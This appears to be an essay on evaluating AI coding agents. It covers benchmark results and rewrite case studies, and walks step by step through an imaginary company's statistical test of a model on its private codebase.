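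Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for the people who saw it.

METR's conclusion is also limited to well-specified tasks, where somebody has written down what a correct result is. It does not imply that agents have improved at the same rate at working out a maintainer's unwritten reasons. A general index can also rise without any gain in programming. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch's index by field. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall because of its record score of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

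Epoch has also tested models on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two in the title, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index. This standard is demanding, close to what Karpathy meant by "agent" in October 2025, and an agent can save a great deal of time without meeting it. The result is compatible with a leap, since a model can improve enormously and still fall short. Giving the same tasks to models from 2025 would show how much closer the newer models come to the standard.

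### Large programs with a known right answer

Some of the most impressive AI coding work of 2026 has been rewriting existing software. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude ported Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The original had about 535,000 lines. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by Engineer's Codex, describes how GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. The engineer who led most of that work estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

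That is more than a small advance over boilerplate. In the terms of the table above, such a project has many thousands of steps, and an agent that couldn't find and repair its own mistakes would never finish one. But mistakes are unusually easy to find in a rewrite, because whenever the agent is unsure what the new program should do, it can run the old one and compare. The agent can also reuse the old code's architecture without knowing the reasons for its design decisions.

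Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, tests whether an agent can rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original program and has its documentation and some example tests, but no internet access. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimates that a person without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The agent's best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so it strictly failed the task, but a user would hardly notice the difference.

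The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 led with 56 percent when the benchmark came out, and that every model failed on the most complex programs. One attempt ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Memorisation may have helped, since most of the target programs are public. Epoch AI argues that it wasn't decisive, because agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others where they did show signs of it.

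MirrorCode requires design, because an agent that can't see the original source has to decide how to divide 16,000 lines into parts, and a very poor division would probably stop it from finishing. The tests don't grade that division, though, and the agent knows every requirement from the start. Agents did much worse in *SlopCodeBench*, where the requirements arrived in stages. The two benchmarks used different programs, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the difference fits the idea that agents have advanced furthest on tasks where the correct behaviour is already defined. Trying the same follow-on changes on the original gotree and the agent's version could test this idea more directly.

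### Models on both sides of December 2025

Entropic Thoughts complained that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for models after Sonnet 4.5. Filling that gap wouldn't take a new method:

1. Choose several models released before the claimed jump and several released after it, from the same company and of similar rank, so that a flagship isn't compared with a cheaper model.
2. Run all of them now, on tasks newer than any of them, with the same budget. Include tasks from altered repositories.
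3. Run each model both in a harness from autumn 2025 and in a current one.
4. Have maintainers judge all the changes blind, by one version of the criteria.
5. Fit a trend to the older models alone, and check whether the newer ones lie above it by more than chance would explain.

The third step separates the effect of the model from the effect of the harness, the program around it. In an invented example, maintainers accept 30 percent of the old model's changes in the old harness. The new harness alone raises this to 40 percent, and the new model alone raises it to 45. If the gains added up, the two together would reach 55 percent. A result of 70 percent would mean that the new model made better use of the new harness's tools than the old model did. People who changed both at once would see a leap of 40 points, more than the two separate gains combined.

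A jump might also appear only on some tasks. If the newer models score far above the trend on ordinary features but only match it in the altered repositories, agents have become more reliable without getting better at following an unusual design. Karpathy's dashboard would then be a fair example of the improvement, and agents would still struggle with nanochat.

Companies withdraw old models, which makes them hard to compare with new ones. If a tester can no longer run a closed model from 2025, they can still have maintainers judge changes it made at the time, as METR did with existing attempts, but only on the old tasks and in the original harness. Models with downloadable weights don't have this problem, because anyone can keep a copy.

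## A complete test on a private codebase, with sample sizes and numbers

Suppose a company has spent ten years writing software that tracks warehouse stock. It wants to know whether a new model understands its private repository well enough to work on it. The company and all its test figures are imaginary, but figures from named sources are real.

### The claim and the decision rule

No result could refute the claim that a model "understands our code", so the team replaces it with four claims that could turn out false:

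- The model's success doesn't depend on familiar names.
- The model follows the project's rules where they depart from common practice.
- Reviewers accept its working changes about as often as the developers' own.
- The next change is no harder to make on its work than on a developer's.

The team then decides what each result would mean. For the first claim, it will count a drop in the disguised repository as real if a statistical test gives a p-value below 0.05, and as unimportant if the whole 95 percent confidence interval lies below 10 points. A result that meets neither condition is inconclusive. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also sets a limit like the 10-point one in advance. Without one, people tend to read "no significant difference" as "no difference".

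The rule has to come before the results because early results are easy to believe. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a comparison on five tasks in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. After three runs of each, the lead was 0.0035 and the interval included zero. A single unlucky run had produced most of the original gap.

### Tasks, recall and a pilot

A team with a backlog of merged pull requests already has most of what it needs for this test. *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks' Multi-Million Line Codebase* describes how Gaba, Mathur and colleagues turned their company's pull requests into tasks. They chose recent, human-written changes that came with good tests and affected only a few modules. They rewrote each description to give the goal and the constraints but not the solution, and set the tests aside for grading. Some tests would have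 rejected valid alternative solutions, so they rewrote those tests by hand.

The warehouse team follows the same steps and finds 140 suitable changes. It drops 14 because a programmer working from the description alone can't pass the tests. Although the code is private, the developers have used coding agents on it, so the team also runs the recall probe. In 6 tasks, the model names an unusual internal function without seeing the repository, so the team drops those too. It sets aside 20 tasks for a pilot, which leaves 100. The team takes only a few tasks from each module because tasks in the same module tend to succeed or fail together.

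In the pilot, the team runs the model twice on the same version of each task, so any difference between the runs is noise. Three of the 20 tasks (15 percent) succeed in one run and fail in the other.

That figure shows how small a drop the full test could detect. In a simplified version of a formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the smallest drop that the test would detect four times out of five is:

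2.8 × √(share of tasks that change result / number of tasks) = 2.8 × √(0.15 / 100) = 0.11

The team goes ahead knowing that 100 tasks could easily miss a drop much smaller than 11 points.

### The original against the disguise

The model attempts each task once in the original repository and once in the disguised one. These are the invented results:

| | Solved in disguise | Failed in disguise | Total |
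|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in original | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| Failed in original | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

Success fell from 70 to 62 percent, with 12 tasks going from success to failure and 4 from failure to success. The test uses only these 16 tasks, because the 84 with the same result in both versions don't help show which version was harder. The pilot suggests that about 15 tasks would have changed anyway, so the evidence for a difference is the 12-to-4 split rather than the total number of changes.

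If the disguise made no difference, each changed task would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 12 or more heads in 16 tosses is 2,517 / 65,536, or 0.038. A split of 4 to 12 would have been just as surprising, so the p-value is double that, about 0.08. This is the exact form of McNemar's test, which *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing models, uses when fewer than 25 results change. A test that treated the two versions as separate samples of 100 tasks would ignore that the tasks were the same and give a p-value of about 0.23.

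The usual formula for the confidence interval gives:

8 ± 1.96 × 100 × √((0.16 − 0.08²) / 100) = 8 ± 7.7 points

That interval, from 0.3 to 15.7, just excludes zero, but the exact test doesn't reach significance. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which standard formulas give intervals that are too narrow when there are few tasks, including in paired comparisons. The team therefore relies on the exact test.

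Under the team's own rule, the result is inconclusive. The best estimate is a drop of 8 points, but the team can't conclude either that the disguise hurt the model or that any harm was under 10 points. A drop of 20 points looks unlikely. The team shouldn't keep adding tasks until the p-value falls below 0.05, because with enough checks it will eventually get a significant result by luck. It can instead plan a new test, which by Miller's formula needs about 190 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 8 points.

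The second claim needs only 20 of the 100 tasks, because the usual pattern is wrong in every one of them. Each depends on a different unusual rule, and for each the team makes an altered copy in which the usual pattern is right. The model succeeds in both versions of 9 tasks and in neither version of 3. In the other 8, it succeeds only where the usual pattern is right. Eight changes in the same direction give a p-value of 2 / 256, or 0.008. The team is testing four claims, any of which could succeed by luck, so it multiplies the p-value by four. The result is still only 0.03, so the team concludes that the model does fall back on common patterns.

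### Blind review and follow-on changes

The model's changes passed the tests in 70 of the original tasks. Each task also has a developer's change, so the team can compare the two. The team hides who wrote each change, as in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), and chooses maintainers who hadn't worked on or reviewed the developers' changes.

The maintainers accept both changes in 36 tasks, only the developer's in 20, only the model's in 6, and neither in 8. They therefore accept 80 percent of the developers' changes, which is the golden baseline, and 60 percent of the model's, which is 75 percent of that baseline. The model's working changes are less acceptable than the developers' (exact p = 0.009, based on the 26 tasks where the verdicts differ). For 17 of the 28 model changes they reject, the maintainers' main objection is that the model overlooked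 something in the repository, such as an existing function.

The 75 percent applies only to changes that passed the tests. Of the model's 100 first attempts, including those that failed the tests, the maintainers would merge 42.

For 30 of the 70 tasks, the project's history contains a later change to the same code. An agent that worked on neither version attempts each later change once from the developer's work and once from the model's. It succeeds on 21 changes when starting from the developers' work and 18 when starting from the model's. Five changes succeed only from the developers' work, and two only from the model's. The p-value is 0.45, but the interval runs from a success rate 7 points higher on the model's work to one 27 points lower, so the team can't conclude that the model's work is as easy to extend.

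### Why more runs can't replace tasks

A team with few tasks may hope to make up for it by running each one many times. Fable 5.1's 38.8 percent on Real-SWE, from Specific Labs, is 31 successes in 80 runs, eight on each of ten tasks. If all 80 runs were independent, the 95 percent margin would be:

1.96 × √(0.3875 × 0.6125 / 80) = 0.107, or about 11 points

They aren't independent, because a model that solves a task once will probably solve it again. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

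design effect = 1 + (runs per task − 1) × correlation

The correlation is 0 if knowing one run's result doesn't help predict another's on the same task, and 1 if every run of a task ends the same way. If it is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, and the 80 runs contain as much information as about 18 independent ones. The margin grows by a factor of √4.5, to about 23 points, so Fable 5.1's success rate on similar tasks could be anywhere from about 16 to 61 percent.

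The 0.5 is an assumption. In Miller's example, where the chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the correlation is one third, which would make the margin about 19 points. In *AgentLens* (2026), the same model attempted 32 scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on 16, so the correlation is clearly not zero.

With a correlation of 0.5, even a million runs of the ten tasks would leave a margin of about 21 points. One run on each of 80 tasks would reduce it to 11 points. More runs would make the result more precise for the ten tasks themselves, where the margin is already about 8 points. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a method for comparing coding agents, limits its conclusions to its selected tasks for this reason.

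Repeating each task is more useful when comparing two models, or two versions of a repository, on the same tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that randomness between runs usually adds more noise to such comparisons than the choice of questions does. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, though no number of answers would bring it below about 6.6.

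The warehouse team could therefore run both versions of its 100 tasks five times each. If most of the changes were noise, as the pilot suggests, this would roughly halve the 8-point margin. Gaba and colleagues report a cost of $1.94 a task for Claude Opus 4.8, so the 1,000 runs would cost about $1,940.

Ranking Real-SWE's eight entries involves 28 pairwise comparisons, so some gaps will look convincing by chance. Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra is four successful runs out of 80. Mandujano Reyes (2026) finds in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* that claims about rank are justified only after allowing for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons. Chandrahas reanalysed nine models on a test with 14,042 questions and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacently ranked models weren't significant.

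### One real ticket

Many teams will start with a single task. *Token Price Is the Wrong Number* (velimattiv, July 2026) describes a test of about a dozen models on one feature from a production codebase. The feature lets people sign in on a device by approving a code elsewhere. velimattiv froze the repository just before the feature was added, removed the history and gave each agent the original ticket. The automated reviewer that decides what velimattiv's team merges, running on Claude Opus 4.8, sent changes back until it approved them.

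Later that month, *The Northern Summer Frontier Models* (velimattiv, 2026) added newer models. In Claude Code, Opus 5 passed review on the first attempt in all five runs. The feature cost an average of $39.70 with an extra step in which Opus 5 reviewed its own work, and $14.49 without it.

After velimattiv read the code, the extra self-review step no longer looked like waste. In the new feature, a person has to approve the device, but the repository's standard login check also accepts an access token, which a program can use. The ticket required the model to follow an existing part of the repository that has the same weakness. At least two of the three runs without self-review copied the weakness, while the runs with self-review blocked tokens. velimattiv thought the runs that copied it were right to follow the convention, and that blocking tokens was arguably beyond the ticket's scope. Which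 version fits the design better depends on whether the team ever meant tokens to work there, which can't be determined from the code alone.

A single ticket can show that a model can do a certain kind of work, and it can reveal problems worth testing for, but it can't give a success rate for other work. Even for this ticket, five successes out of five are weak evidence. The usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, which is absurd, while the Wilson interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend runs from 57 to 100 percent.

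Running one task more times doesn't necessarily produce a ranking either. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran agents 584 times to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Results from identical runs of one agent and model typically varied more than the averages for different agent-model combinations. Telling the agents apart would have taken about 39 to 113 runs of each.

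The reviewer was also a weak judge of correctness. On a second task, which had 38 unit tests, it approved code that passed as few as 12. The reviewer model also changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 during the work, so Opus 5 was judging its own changes, and models tend to rate their own work leniently. velimattiv acknowledges most of these limits, reports that most of the striking early results disappeared on a second run, and calls a single measurement "a hypothesis, not a fact".

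### Settings that change the result

The warehouse team fixes six settings before its first run and reports them with the scores:

- **Harness.** Kimi K3 passed velimattiv's review at the first attempt in Kimi Code, with a change of 2,428 lines. In GitHub Copilot it needed three rounds and produced 7,311 lines. There was only one run of each.
- **Effort.** Many models let the user choose how much reasoning they do. When velimattiv set Claude Code to low effort, the cost of writing the feature with Sonnet 5 fell from about $10 to $5.24, but the change needed a second round of review.
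- **Prompt detail.** A description that explains why a fix is right gives away much of the work. The team uses the same wording for every model and every version of the repository.
- **Internet and history.** Gaba and colleagues also had to seal the project's history, after some scores looked too good. Epoch AI reports that agents on DeepSWE, a benchmark of newly written tasks, work without internet access.
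- **Attempts.** In Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, one agent solved 34.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified on an average attempt. It solved 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 percent all five times.
- **Feedback.** METR's agents had one attempt, while velimattiv's could revise their work after each review. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, argue that these designs support different claims, because recovering from a mistake is a skill in itself. Feedback doesn't improve everything, though. In about thirty of velimattiv's runs, the rounds of review hardly changed how many unit tests the code passed.

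### What each result permits

The warehouse team can conclude that the model completes most of its tasks, that it falls back on common patterns where the project's rules are unusual, and that its working changes are less acceptable than the developers'. The team can't yet conclude anything about familiar names or later changes. The table covers other results a team might get. Each conclusion applies only to one repository, one kind of task and one set of settings.

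| Pattern of results | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The model recalls lines of the solution before seeing the repository | Success on that task isn't evidence that it read the code |
| The drop in disguise is clearly within the bound set beforehand | Its success depends little on the original names, though it may still copy nearby code |
| Success clearly drops in disguise | It relied on the original names, because they were either familiar or informative |
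| The interval for the drop includes both zero and the bound | None yet; the team needs more runs or more tasks |
| It succeeds in both the original and the altered repository | It follows the rule that the code actually uses |
| It succeeds only where the usual pattern is right | It falls back on common patterns when the rule is unusual |
| Its changes pass the tests, but reviewers accept fewer of them than of the developers' | It writes working code that suits the project less well than the developers' code |
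| Reviewers accept both equally, but later changes fail more often on the model's work | Its changes have a cost that reviewers missed |
| Acceptance and later changes both match the developers' within the bounds | Its working changes are about as good for the codebase as the developers' |
| It completes one ticket | It can do that ticket |
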